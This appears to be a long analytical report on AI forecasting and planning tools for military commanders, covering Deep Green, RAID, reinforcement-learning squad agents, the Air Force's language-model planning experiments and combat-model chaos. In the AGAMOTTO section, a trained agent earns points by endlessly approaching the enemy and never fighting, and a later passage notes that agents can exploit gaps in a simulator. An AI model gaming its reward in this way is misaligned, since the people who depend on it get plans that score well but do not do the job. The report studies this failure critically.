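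### How pruning can hide the truth

Withdrawal now has a probability of just under 0.05. If the software prunes every future below 0.05, it deletes withdrawal and rescales the other two. Then a second drone films much of the reserve driving away from the river. The probability of seeing that is 0.9 in a withdrawal and 0.05 in either attack.

| Future | Likelihood of the report | Full calculation, before | Full calculation, after | Pruned system, before | Pruned system, after |
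|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern attack | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Southern attack | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Withdrawal | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

The full calculation makes withdrawal the most likely future, while the pruned system still gives the southern attack 71 percent. Its odds have not changed, because the report was equally unlikely under both of the futures it kept. A commander would see a steady forecast even though the evidence now favors withdrawal. More reports of the same kind would not help, because pruning set the probability of withdrawal to zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The same is true of any future left out from the start because nobody drew it and no simulation produced it.

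Which futures a fixed cutoff removes also depends on how finely the software divides them. A 5 percent cutoff can keep at most twenty futures. If the software treats withdrawal along each of ten roads as a separate future with odds of 3 percent, it prunes all ten, even though the total chance of withdrawal is 30 percent. The software can avoid this by adding up the odds of related futures before applying the cutoff.

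The choice of which futures to keep should also depend on their consequences. A 4 percent chance of losing 500 soldiers means an expected loss of 20, while a 40 percent chance of losing 10 means an expected loss of 4. A cutoff based on odds alone would delete the first future, which is more dangerous, and keep the second.

### Losing a future by chance

Software can lose a possible future even without a cutoff. A particle filter represents the odds with a large set of simulated cases, called particles, each a complete guess about where the enemy is and what it is doing. After a report, the filter gives more weight to particles that made the report likely. It then usually draws a new set at random according to those weights, so particles with high weights get copied and many with low weights disappear.

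After the fuel-truck report, withdrawal has odds of 0.045. If the filter draws only 20 particles, there is a 39 percent chance that none of them represents a withdrawal. With 100 particles, the chance is about 1 percent. But if the filter redraws the 100 particles ten times, the chance that withdrawal disappears is over 40 percent, even if no further report counts against it. The surviving particles also tend to be copies of a few earlier ones, so a thousand particles may contain only a handful of different guesses.

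Using more particles reduces the problem, as does redrawing only when the weights have become very uneven. Engineers also make small random changes to the copies, which can restore variety in position or speed. These changes won't turn a particle that represents an attack into one that represents a withdrawal, so engineers add some new particles not derived from the old ones.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep an unlikely future's odds, which are a single number, but stop simulating it in detail, since simulation uses most of the computing power. In SAIC's design, the software would not simulate futures below a minimum probability, but it could simulate them later if their odds rose. To keep those odds current, the software still needs a rough estimate of how well each unsimulated future fits new reports.

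The software can also restore futures that it has discarded. SAIC's design makes this easier by leaving a node in the graph wherever the software prunes a path, recording the state of the battle and the reason for stopping. If the software restores withdrawal at 5 percent and reapplies the latest report, the odds rise to 49 percent, close to the result of the full calculation. Without that step, they stay at 5 percent until more evidence arrives. The software therefore has to store recent reports as well as the current odds.

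Reseeding works only for futures that somebody has already thought of. To allow for others, the software can reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose the pruned system gives this category 5 percent and assumes that each of five kinds of report is equally likely, at 0.2, if "none of these" is true. The film of vehicles leaving the river raises the category's probability to 17 percent. A second independent report of the same kind raises it to 46 percent, and a third to 77 percent. Because the 0.2 is a guess and the category doesn't describe an enemy plan, a high probability is mainly a reason for the staff to reconsider what the enemy might be doing.

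An alarm can do much the same without that guess. Before the software rescales the odds, it adds up the products, and the total is the probability it had given to the report. A very low total means that every future explains the data badly. For the pruned system, the total was 0.05. One such report is weak evidence, because it would occur by chance one time in 20, but three independent ones in a row would occur only one time in 8,000. Any sufficiently detailed report, such as two vehicles at one exact spot at 00:43, is improbable in every future, so the software should compare the total with the totals it would normally expect.

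Rescaling removes this warning from the odds. A display that shows only "southern attack, 71 percent" looks the same whether the two remaining futures explain the evidence well or badly. It should also show how well the best-fitting future explains the evidence.

### When a branch must be ready

The decision point sets the deadline for a branch. The brigade's lead column reaches the fork at 02:00. If the commander needs 20 minutes to choose and get orders to the column, the branch must be ready by 01:40. The software must request the branch early enough for it to be produced by then.

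If Deep Green met its first-year goal of 30 minutes, the request would have to go in by 01:10. Meeting the final goal of three minutes would move that deadline to 01:37, leaving 27 more minutes for reports to arrive. A generator that works in seconds, as the Army hopes COA-GPT will, would add at most another three minutes.

Surdu told AFCEA that nobody would know how much warning the software could give until somebody had built it. One of DARPA's measures of the program's performance was whether the warning came early enough for commanders and staffs to do better with the system than without it. That is a more useful test than accuracy alone, because a forecast of a southern attack that becomes nearly certain at 01:55 is accurate but too late for the brigade to use.

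The deadline can move, since the column may drive faster than planned and reach the fork before 02:00. Pratt and colleagues note that tasks ending at a set time or place are easier to schedule than those ending with an event such as enemy fire. If a branch depends on such an event, the staff can only estimate its deadline and prepare early.

### The cost of replanning too often

The software can update the odds with every report because each update takes very little computation. Issuing new orders is slower and riskier because every unit has to receive new routes and times, and some may act on the old orders while others follow the new ones.

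Suppose the northern route delays the brigade by four hours if the enemy reserve gets there first and not at all otherwise. The ford always adds an hour, and each change of orders adds half an hour. If p is the chance that the reserve gets there first, staying on the northern route delays the brigade by 4p hours on average, while changing to the ford delays it by 1.5 hours. The brigade should change only if p is above 37.5 percent. Once it has orders for the ford, going back north adds 4p + 0.5 hours on average, compared with 1 hour for continuing, so it should return only if p falls below 12.5 percent.

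Between those two values, the brigade should keep its current orders. If the software ignored the time lost in changing orders, it would switch at 25 percent in both directions. The orders would then change every time the forecast went from 20 to 30 percent or back, and six changes would use up three hours of darkness.

The software also needs a rule for when to recalculate the futures themselves. The USC team's fixed intervals are simple, but an event just after one update isn't reflected until the next. Pratt and Franceschini (2009), in *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Time-Critical Planning/Replanning*, propose using incoming reports to trigger recalculation. Their software compares each report with its database. If the report is new or contradicts the database, the software reruns the parts of the futures graph that depend on it and checks whether the current plan still works. A person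 then decides whether to change the plan. For example, if a report said that the river had risen, the software would rerun only the futures that use the ford.

If a report matches what is already in the database, the software updates the record but does not rerun the models. This saves much computing, but it can miss evidence. Suppose a drone finds the enemy reserve still parked in the wood at 01:30. Its position has not changed, but it has less time to reach the northern site before dawn, so the odds of an attack there should fall. A better rule would also rerun the models when a predicted event has failed to happen.

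Deep Green relied mainly on people to write new options, so every future that the software flagged for new options would take time from officers who were also running the battle. Surdu wanted the software to alert them only at critical times, but doing so again depends on how well it ranks the futures.

### How Deep Green ended, and what survived

DARPA planned three phases of about a year each, starting in early 2008, and then a handover to the Army. Surdu expected Deep Green to become an icon on the screen of Command Post of the Future, software that Army headquarters already used for planning. Defense Industry Daily was more cautious. It noted that few DARPA projects succeed completely, and suggested that parts of Deep Green might prove useful even if the whole did not.

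The interface was the part that survived. After the first two phases, DARPA gave the software company Adapx a further $1.8 million to provide speech and sketch input, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution*. This work led to Sketch-Thru-Plan, which Hyssos Tech later offered as a planning product. In a January 2013 trial, twelve soldiers who already knew Command Post of the Future placed units and symbols on a map more than twice as fast with Sketch-Thru-Plan as with the system they knew, after half an hour of training. The trial measured how quickly soldiers could enter a plan, but it did not test forecasts.

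Deep Green seems to have wound down around 2011, and DARPA does not appear to have published test results for Blitzkrieg or Crystal Ball, so it is unclear whether the forecasts were inaccurate, took too long, or worked well enough but were not adopted by the Army. Surdu had told AFCEA that Deep Green would be a success if people were still using it in 20 years and "none of the code that we wrote is in it anymore". The 20-year mark is about a year away, and the Army has not announced a fielded successor to Crystal Ball.

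## Generating new plans fast enough: simulation, reinforcement learning and language models

In the river example, a southern attack is now 68 percent likely, and the brigade has no branch for it. Deep Green would have asked officers to write one. Software can also do part of that work by simulating a plan that somebody proposes, training an agent to find one inside a simulation, or generating one with a language model.

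| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Time | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat simulation | A plan, both sides' positions, the terrain and an assumed enemy response | Arrival times, firing ranges and losses | Minutes per run | New plans, or anything missing from the simulator |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator, starting positions and a scoring system | An agent whose moves form a plan | Hours of training | Anything missing from the simulator, or aims missing from the scoring |
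| Language model | Orders, reports and sometimes maps | One or more written plans | Seconds to a few minutes | Movement and combat over time, unless it can also run a simulator |

### Simulating a proposed plan

A combat simulator moves units along the routes in a plan and calculates when they arrive, at what range they open fire and how many soldiers each side loses. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that does this for small units, as part of the NGC2 program. A squad leader draws a route in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that US forces already use widely. The prototype, also called AGAMOTTO, then copies the route and the squad's position into a military simulator named RIDE.

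In the first tests, the simulated squad followed its route correctly. Corbett expects the movement times, firing ranges and casualty estimates to help with planning, but RIDE's soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery, and they move in fixed formations. These gaps are serious because the test area is a large mock village. A real squad that cleared it house by house would probably take much longer than the simulated one.

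The simulator can run at 50 times real speed, so it can simulate four hours of fighting in just under five minutes. But one run shows only one way the fight could go. With 100 runs, an estimated success rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The staff would need about 400 runs of each plan to distinguish one that works 60 percent of the time from one that works 50 percent of the time. A small unit may have only one machine, which would need 32 hours to complete the runs for each plan.

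### AGAMOTTO: training an agent to find a plan

Reinforcement learning can start without a plan. An agent acts in the simulator, gains points for good results and loses points for bad ones. Over many attempts, called episodes, it shifts toward the actions that earn more points. The path the trained agent takes is the plan.

Corbett tested whether a small unit could do this with its own equipment. A friendly squad had to destroy an enemy squad in Razish, a mock village at Fort Irwin. Each side had about ten soldiers with small arms and no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The agent's only inputs were its own position and the position of its objective. Training ran at 50 times real speed on one desktop computer, which costs $4,000 to $5,000 including its Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. Corbett set a six-hour limit, roughly the time squads and platoons have for planning.

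Early attempts took more than eight hours. The baseline version later finished in 228.9 minutes, but its squad averaged zero enemy kills per episode. Corbett then trained four more versions, each with one change.

| Version | Average reward | Training time (minutes) | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 228.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 155.2 | 0 | 0 |
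| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter learning horizon | 8.66 | 211.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual casualties | 2.04 | 211.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All five versions finished within six hours, and none met the criterion for success. The three with the highest rewards never killed anyone. Corbett blames a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one that the agent never found.

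The scoring system helps explain why the agent settled on this one. The agent earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, plus 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed. It lost 5 points if the friendly squad was destroyed, plus 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points. An episode ended after 5,000 steps, and there was no penalty for running out of time.

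A squad that never fought could earn points only by moving closer to the enemy. If it made one decision per step and moved closer every time, it would earn 10 points, so the averages of 7.75 to 8.66 fit a squad that spent most of each episode approaching. Pacing back and forth would also have earned up to 3 points, because the squad lost only 0.0008 points for each step away from the enemy.

Suppose the squad reached the enemy after 1,000 such decisions, with 2 points. Killing all ten enemy soldiers without a loss would bring its total to 11.5, while losing everyone without killing anyone would bring it to −8. To average more than 8.2 by attacking, the squad would have to win more than 83 percent of its fights. An agent that begins with random movements wins far fewer than that, so it would learn to avoid fighting. The training also reduced the value of future points by 1 percent per decision,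 so a victory 500 decisions away counted for less than 1 percent of its value.

The only version that killed any enemies did not score individual casualties. In the other versions, losing one soldier to kill one enemy soldier lowered the score by 0.05 points, so removing casualty scoring may have encouraged fighting. The difference could also be due to chance, because there is only one result for each version.

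Training would also have been too slow for the brigade. To finish by 01:40, the baseline would have needed to start at 21:51, more than an hour before the drone found the enemy reserve in the wood. An army could instead train an agent in advance on many situations, which would then respond almost immediately. But *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that such agents often do badly when faced with new vehicles, weapons or deployments.

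Corbett proposes starting the agent from the squad leader's own plan instead of random movements. One method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains the agent to act so much like the leader that a second network cannot tell them apart. GAIL uses no mission score, so the agent copies the plan without looking for a better one.

Corbett prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), which uses both the plan and the score. It weights each recorded action by e^(A/λ), where A, the advantage, is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice, and λ sets how selective the weighting is. If λ is 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. The agent therefore copies the better parts of the leader's plan more strongly than the worse parts, and can still improve on them.

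Corbett has not yet tested either method. AWAC would give the agent an example of reaching the enemy and attacking. But if the scoring stayed the same, the agent would still earn almost as many points by endlessly approaching the enemy as by winning.

### Language models and the Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2024, COA-GPT showed that a language model doesn't need new training for each battle. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), COA-GPT put military doctrine in the model's prompt and accepted mission information as text or images.

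The US Air Force has since compared planning software with human crews in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, developers from six companies and one military team watched crews work by hand, built tools to help them, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The Air Force has not named the companies or described the models inside the tools.

| Date | Task | Speed and output | Quality |
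|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Recommend actions against a target | Faster decisions, without a figure | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| July–August 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes by hand | "On par" with humans; one tool's recommendations 70% valid |
| September 2025 | Build a full course of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes by hand | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for humans |
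| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure |
| July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No figure | No figure |

After the first experiment, Colonel Christopher Cannon said that machine support could "improve decision quality" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). But he also told Breaking Defense that machine errors were on par with human ones, which suggests that the main gain was in speed.

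The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the software's accuracy in the second experiment on par with human performance. But Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Both statements can be true if the human crews also made many mistakes.

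Breaking Defense (2025) calculated from Claude's figures that the software was about 400 times faster per option. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent 30 seconds checking each solution would need two and a half hours for one problem.

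In the third experiment, the best tool did much better than the human crews. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports 97 percent for the tool and 48 percent for the crews, but gives no results for the other tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, explained several limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material, which the crews often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had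 also cleaned up all the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. During a battle, there would be no time to prepare incoming data this way.

The third experiment also provides little evidence that the software could handle bad weather, which made the plan fail in Claude's example. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organizers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

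Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If each step were right 97 percent of the time and the errors were independent, 67 percent of plans would have no errors. The 2026 experiments were therefore a more demanding test, because they connected several tools.

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that, in May, a captain said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The July scenarios included rules of engagement that changed in real time, which is closer to replanning during a battle. But Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* doesn't report how quickly plans were generated in July or what share of them were viable.

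### What current language models leave out

Before a staff writes a course of action, it does a mission analysis to work out what its orders require, what it must not do, what it still needs to know, and when the commander will have to decide. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this step. The study comes mainly from Scale AI, the lead contractor for Thunderforge.

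Experts invented ten crises set in real places and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, including some unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. Each language model had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that the experts had written. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them.

| Part of the test | Share of requirements met |
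|---|---|
| Facts stated in one document | 58% |
| Conclusions that combine several facts | 49% |
| Judgments that the model must infer | 33% |
| Limits on what the force must or must not do | 72% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander still needs | 31% |

These are averages across 16 of the models. The low score for decision points matters most for replanning, because if a model misses a decision point that the brigade reaches at 02:00, nobody will ask for a branch plan in time to use it.

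About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". That phrase isn't false, but a staff could not use it to decide whom to call. The briefs also contained three to five flagged mistakes on average, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. That mistake would make a plan seem more certain than the tracks or forecast behind it justify.

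More computing time did not reliably improve the briefs. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of five models from low to high, some scores rose and others fell, none by more than 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the crises. An army that depended on a model like this would need a backup.

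The test does not show whether human planners would do better. No planners wrote briefs for comparison, partly because a team needs a week or more to write one. Four experts who graded a sample of the models' work split evenly on 26 of 190 judgments, so even trained planners can disagree about what counts as a good answer. A staff with only an hour might also leave out much of what the experts required.

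### Planning without a connection

The strongest language models usually run in large data centers, which a brigade may not be able to connect to during a battle. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested smaller models on a laptop without an internet connection. Software searched Brazilian Air Force manuals for relevant passages and gave them to the models, which answered ten multiple-choice questions about radar and antennas.

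| Model | Score with an explanation | Time per question | Score with the answer only | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 8/10 | 122 s | 8/10 | 43 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion parameters | 8/10 | 228 s | 8/10 | 142 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5/10 | 44 s | 7/10 | 3 s |

Three of the four human analysts who took the test got every question right, and the fourth scored 8. They took 26.5 minutes on average, compared with 7.1 minutes for Qwen when it gave only the answers. When Qwen had to explain its answers in two to four lines, it took 20.3 minutes, which removed most of its speed advantage. The two larger models were slow because they did not fit in the graphics card's memory, so the laptop had to keep moving data in and out.

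The questions tested whether the software could find facts in a manual, which is much easier than writing a plan. A branch for the river crossing would be far longer than a four-line explanation, so these models would probably take many minutes to write one on the same laptop. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer small models should be more accurate. A brigade could also carry a better computer but would have to power and protect it.

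### Checking a plan before anyone uses it

A plan that a language model generates in eight seconds may still send a truck farther than its fuel allows. Ordinary software can catch such mistakes by comparing the plan with fixed limits on speed, fuel, range and ammunition. For example, if the plan gives a column an hour to cover 30 km but the column can average only 20 km/h, the software calculates that it will arrive half an hour late. The language model then rewrites that part of the plan, and the software checks it again.

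Huang and colleagues built this loop into a planning system at Zhengzhou University in China. One language-model agent proposes routes, a second estimates the success, losses and time for each, and a third turns the results into a timed plan. A rule-based checker sends any violations back for repair. The system then runs the plan in a two-dimensional simulator, where bombers and fighters attack a target behind several layers of air defenses. The simulated defender predicts where the aircraft will go and moves its defenses to stop them.

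| Planner | Success rate in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Full system | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% |
| GLM-5 | 13% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 3% |

The wide range of results shows why a staff should test a plan as well as read it. The reacting defender raised the plans' failure rate by an average of 31.8 percent compared with a traditional rule-based test, so a plan that has beaten only a scripted enemy may be weaker than it looks. How well such predictions hold up against a real enemy is a separate problem.

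The simulation also had the attackers follow their original plan to the end, whatever the defender did. This made plans easier to compare, but the results didn't reflect the value of a good branch. To test a branch, the simulator would have to let the attackers switch to it when its conditions were met.

A plan can also succeed in simulation only because the simulator leaves something out. If soldiers in RIDE cannot take cover in buildings, a trained agent may learn to walk down the middle of a street because nobody can ambush it from a window. The more thoroughly software searches for high-scoring plans, the more likely it is to find one that depends on such an omission. Officers therefore need to know what the simulator leaves out.

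A rule check or simulation that uses the same data as the plan will not reveal that the data is wrong. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) give the example of an inaccurate assessment of the enemy's plans, which can cause the friendly plan built on it to fail. They add that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited, so there is little evidence of how often this happens.

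The ford creates the same problem for the brigade. Suppose its lighter vehicles can cross water up to 1.0 m deep, and the last reading, from noon, was 0.8 m. A new plan to use the ford passes the rule check, and every vehicle gets across in all 100 simulations, which all use the noon depth. But after the rain, the river is 1.2 m deep. The software could reveal this risk by repeating the simulation with other plausible depths. If the plan fails whenever the water is deeper than 1.0 m, the staff knows it needs a new reading before sending the column south.

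## How well the forecasts hold against a live opponent

The enemy reserve's commander can watch the brigade and change plans, so a forecast of the reserve's movements needs testing against people who are trying to win. DARPA ran such tests between 2004 and 2008 in its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) program, whose methods SAIC later planned to borrow for Deep Green.

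RAID's software predicted what insurgents would do next in urban combat. One part inferred each enemy team's goals and mood from its behavior. Another treated the battle as a board game and searched a small number of promising moves for both sides. Since each side's best move depends on the other's, the software recommended a plan for the friendly force and forecast the enemy's actions together.

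A separate deception module looked for feints, decoys and hidden units. According to *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005), it took into account factors including what the enemy probably knew about the friendly force and how much effort a deception would take. It could offer several explanations of the same reports, each with a likelihood and supporting evidence.

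### The 2005 wargames

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports RAID's first two experiments. In each game, an American force of 18 four-soldier teams and five Stryker armored vehicles fought 20 three-person insurgent teams in a simulated city. The American missions included defending buildings, capturing an insurgent leader and rescuing a downed aircrew. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics.

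The same American commander played each two-hour scenario twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. The insurgent players did not know whether the commander was using RAID or the staff. DARPA scored each game on progress toward the mission, casualties on both sides and harm to civilians.

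RAID's forecasts covered the next 30 minutes and took an average of two minutes to produce, with a maximum of five. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. In the second experiment's nine pairs, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff.

The gap was much wider in forecasts of enemy locations, where the staff's average error was about twice RAID's. In some games, RAID placed 19 of the 20 insurgent teams to within one building. It also recognized demoralized teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. In one game, RAID labeled a team on the American flank "cowardly", so the commander pressed on without reinforcing that flank, and the team never attacked.

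The deception module had less to detect because neither side could hide anything. The insurgent players attempted nine feints, of which RAID caught four and the staff caught three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant. They also don't report the number of false alarms, which matters because a module that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

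### Was the software better than the staff?

If RAID and the staff had been equally good, RAID would still have won at least 11 of 18 pairs about 24 percent of the time. The result is compatible with a true winning rate for RAID from about 36 to 83 percent, so the staff could have been the better adviser.

The scores are only slightly stronger evidence. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of the difference at 81 percent, meaning chance alone would produce an advantage this large nearly one time in five, while researchers usually want less than one in twenty. They also report a standard deviation of 10 points. If that describes the differences between paired scores, DARPA would have needed about 60 pairs for an 80 percent chance of confirming a 3-point advantage.

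Ownby and Kott conclude that there is statistically significant evidence that RAID was at least as accurate and effective as the staff. The battle scores don't support this, because a real difference in either direction could easily go undetected in so few games. The twofold gap in location errors is better evidence because it is large, but the conditions made forecasting much easier than it would be in battle.

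Both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit, "much like a chess game". Play stopped every 15 minutes while the commander received a new forecast, so the time RAID took to calculate mattered little. Each game took place within a square kilometer, which limited how wrong a location forecast could be. The software's developers had used the same simulator to study both sides' tactics. A real enemy's weapons and movements could differ from the simulated ones.

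Commanders using RAID had to follow its general recommendations, so the battle scores reflected both its plans and its forecasts. This rule may also have made the forecasts more accurate, because RAID predicted how the insurgents would respond to its recommended plan, and the commander then carried out roughly that plan. A commander free to reject the advice would often have departed from the plan the forecast assumed.

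### When the enemy could hide

Later experiments no longer provided full information. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes games in which each side began with information on only about 20 to 25 percent of the other side. During the battle, the American commander received only what soldiers and sensors could realistically report, and some of those reports were wrong.

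To measure accuracy, the researchers drew a circle around every estimated enemy location and enlarged the circles until they contained half of the real ones. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 m or less in 60 percent of RAID's estimates, and 115 m or less in the same share of the staff's. It was 50 m or less in 33.9 percent of RAID's estimates, compared with 9.6 percent of the staff's.

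These figures measure how well RAID located hidden insurgents at the present moment, not how well it forecast. The scoring method also ignores the half of the enemy that an estimate placed least accurately, so an estimate could get a perfect score while missing ten teams waiting in ambush. Slow recording may account for part of the staff's error, since staff members entered new estimates for the researchers only about every 15 minutes, while RAID's log had a location for every minute.

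The only detailed battle scores from this period come from *Linguistic Geometry Tools*, a sales brochure from STILMAN Advanced Strategies, the company that wrote RAID's movement software. It reports that in July 2006 the commander did better with RAID than with the staff in 14 of 18 pairs. In five of those 14, the commander lost to the insurgents when helped by the staff and beat them when helped by RAID. RAID's average score was about 10 percent higher. DARPA had planned to limit what each side knew in this phase.

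If RAID and the staff had been equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only about 1.5 percent of the time. The brochure states 98 percent confidence in the "correctness" of RAID's plans. That figure matches this calculation, so it probably means that RAID's advantage was unlikely to be luck, not that 98 percent of its plans were right.

After each game, the insurgent commander guessed whether the opponent had used RAID, and was wrong in 16 of 36 cases. This is close to chance, so the insurgents probably did not play differently against the software. But the American commander again had to use RAID's plan. The July result is therefore fairly good evidence for the whole system in this type of game, and weaker evidence for its forecasts.

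The public claims about the forecasts themselves are more modest. RAID's program manager, Alexander Kott, wrote a magazine article that a blog reposted as *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (2008). It describes forecasts from 10 minutes to two hours ahead and calls them comparable to the staff's and "occasionally even significantly more accurate". In 2005, the staff's error had been twice RAID's, so RAID's advantage seems to have shrunk once the enemy could hide and the forecasts extended further ahead. DARPA's original goal for the last phase was to forecast at least five hours ahead.

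Matching a staff's predictions is also a low bar. The article quotes Joe Moore, a retired colonel who commanded the opposing force at the Army's National Training Center, as saying that visiting units "can rarely predict" that force's positions or intent. Kott concluded that neither people nor computers can predict an intelligent adversary with near certainty.

In August 2007, RAID moved from simulator tests to an exercise with real soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A company commander used it from a vehicle, and it answered dozens of requests during a mission of several hours. It estimated where insurgents might be hiding, setting ambushes or planning to retreat. Kott reports encouraging feedback from the soldiers but gives no accuracy figures for the exercise.

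In *Kinetic and Cyber*, Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) found that commanders in RAID's games scored higher when their picture of the enemy was more accurate. Some of this correlation may arise because a winning force usually gets to see more of the enemy. Kott and colleagues attribute much of the staff's error to fixation on familiar enemy patterns, even after contrary evidence arrived.

### Why forecasts get worse with time

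A drone can film the enemy reserve's vehicles but not its orders. Software has to infer the orders from the unit's behavior, which often fits several intentions. Vehicles leaving the wood at 00:30 could be heading for the northern site or moving to a better hiding place. Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, in *Real-Time Agent Characterization and Prediction*, add that software also needs to infer emotions such as fear to make a useful forecast, since a frightened unit may not carry out its orders.

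The uncertainty grows each time the enemy makes another choice. Suppose the software has an 80 percent chance of correctly predicting what the reserve will do in each ten-minute period, given that it was right about the previous ones. It then has a 51 percent chance of being right about the entire next half hour and a 7 percent chance of being right about the entire next two hours.

Some of those choices will be responses to the brigade. If the reserve's commander sees the column turn south, a northern attack makes less sense than it did ten minutes earlier, even if the original forecast was correct. Gallitelli cites the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who argued that neither side can be certain of the effects of its actions because the other side reacts. Gallitelli also warns that forecasts based on past behavior cannot predict when an enemy will act unconventionally.

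### When more soldiers lose the battle

A forecast can also go wrong because a tiny difference at the start changes the result. In the RAND study *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1991), Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa showed this with a simple simulated battle in which adding troops to one side sometimes made that side lose. They traced the effect to rules that send reinforcements according to the state of the battle.

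In a small example of how this can happen, a defender has 500 soldiers. Each hour, every 100 attackers put 5 defenders out of action, and every 100 defenders put 10 attackers out of action. The defender checks the balance of forces every hour, calls for 300 reserves once the attacker is at least twice as strong, and retreats if the attacker is at least two and a half times as strong. The reserves take three and a half hours to arrive.

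| Hour | Attacker's advantage, starting with 990 | Attacker's advantage, starting with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 2.00: defender calls the reserves |
| 1 | 2.09: defender calls the reserves | 2.11 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 2.59: defender retreats | 1.33: reserves have arrived |

With 990 soldiers, the attacker wins half an hour before the reserves arrive. With ten more, the attacker triggers the call for reserves an hour earlier and eventually loses. A drone's count of the attackers could easily be off by ten, so one run of this simulation would be very weak evidence of who was going to win.

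In the RAND model, the winner switches many times as one side grows from 700 to 1,800 troops against an opponent's 450. In other parts of the model, adding troops helps steadily, as one would expect, so an analyst who tested only those parts would miss the problem.

This matters for choosing between plans as well as for predicting results. Few modelers claim that a combat model can predict the exact outcome of a battle, but many claim it can identify the better of two options. A journal version of the study, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), argues that even this comparison is reliable only if adding strength never makes the modeled outcome worse. Otherwise, the software might advise the brigade to leave a company behind because of a quirk in the model.

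Other modelers replied that the effect comes partly from fixed thresholds that no sensible commander would follow. In the example, an officer who saw the attacker's advantage at 1.98 and rising would not wait another hour to ask for help. When modelers replaced the fixed thresholds with rules that took the mission into account, most of the reversals disappeared. Making small random changes to the model's settings between repeated runs also helps, because the estimated chance of winning then usually changes smoothly as forces grow.

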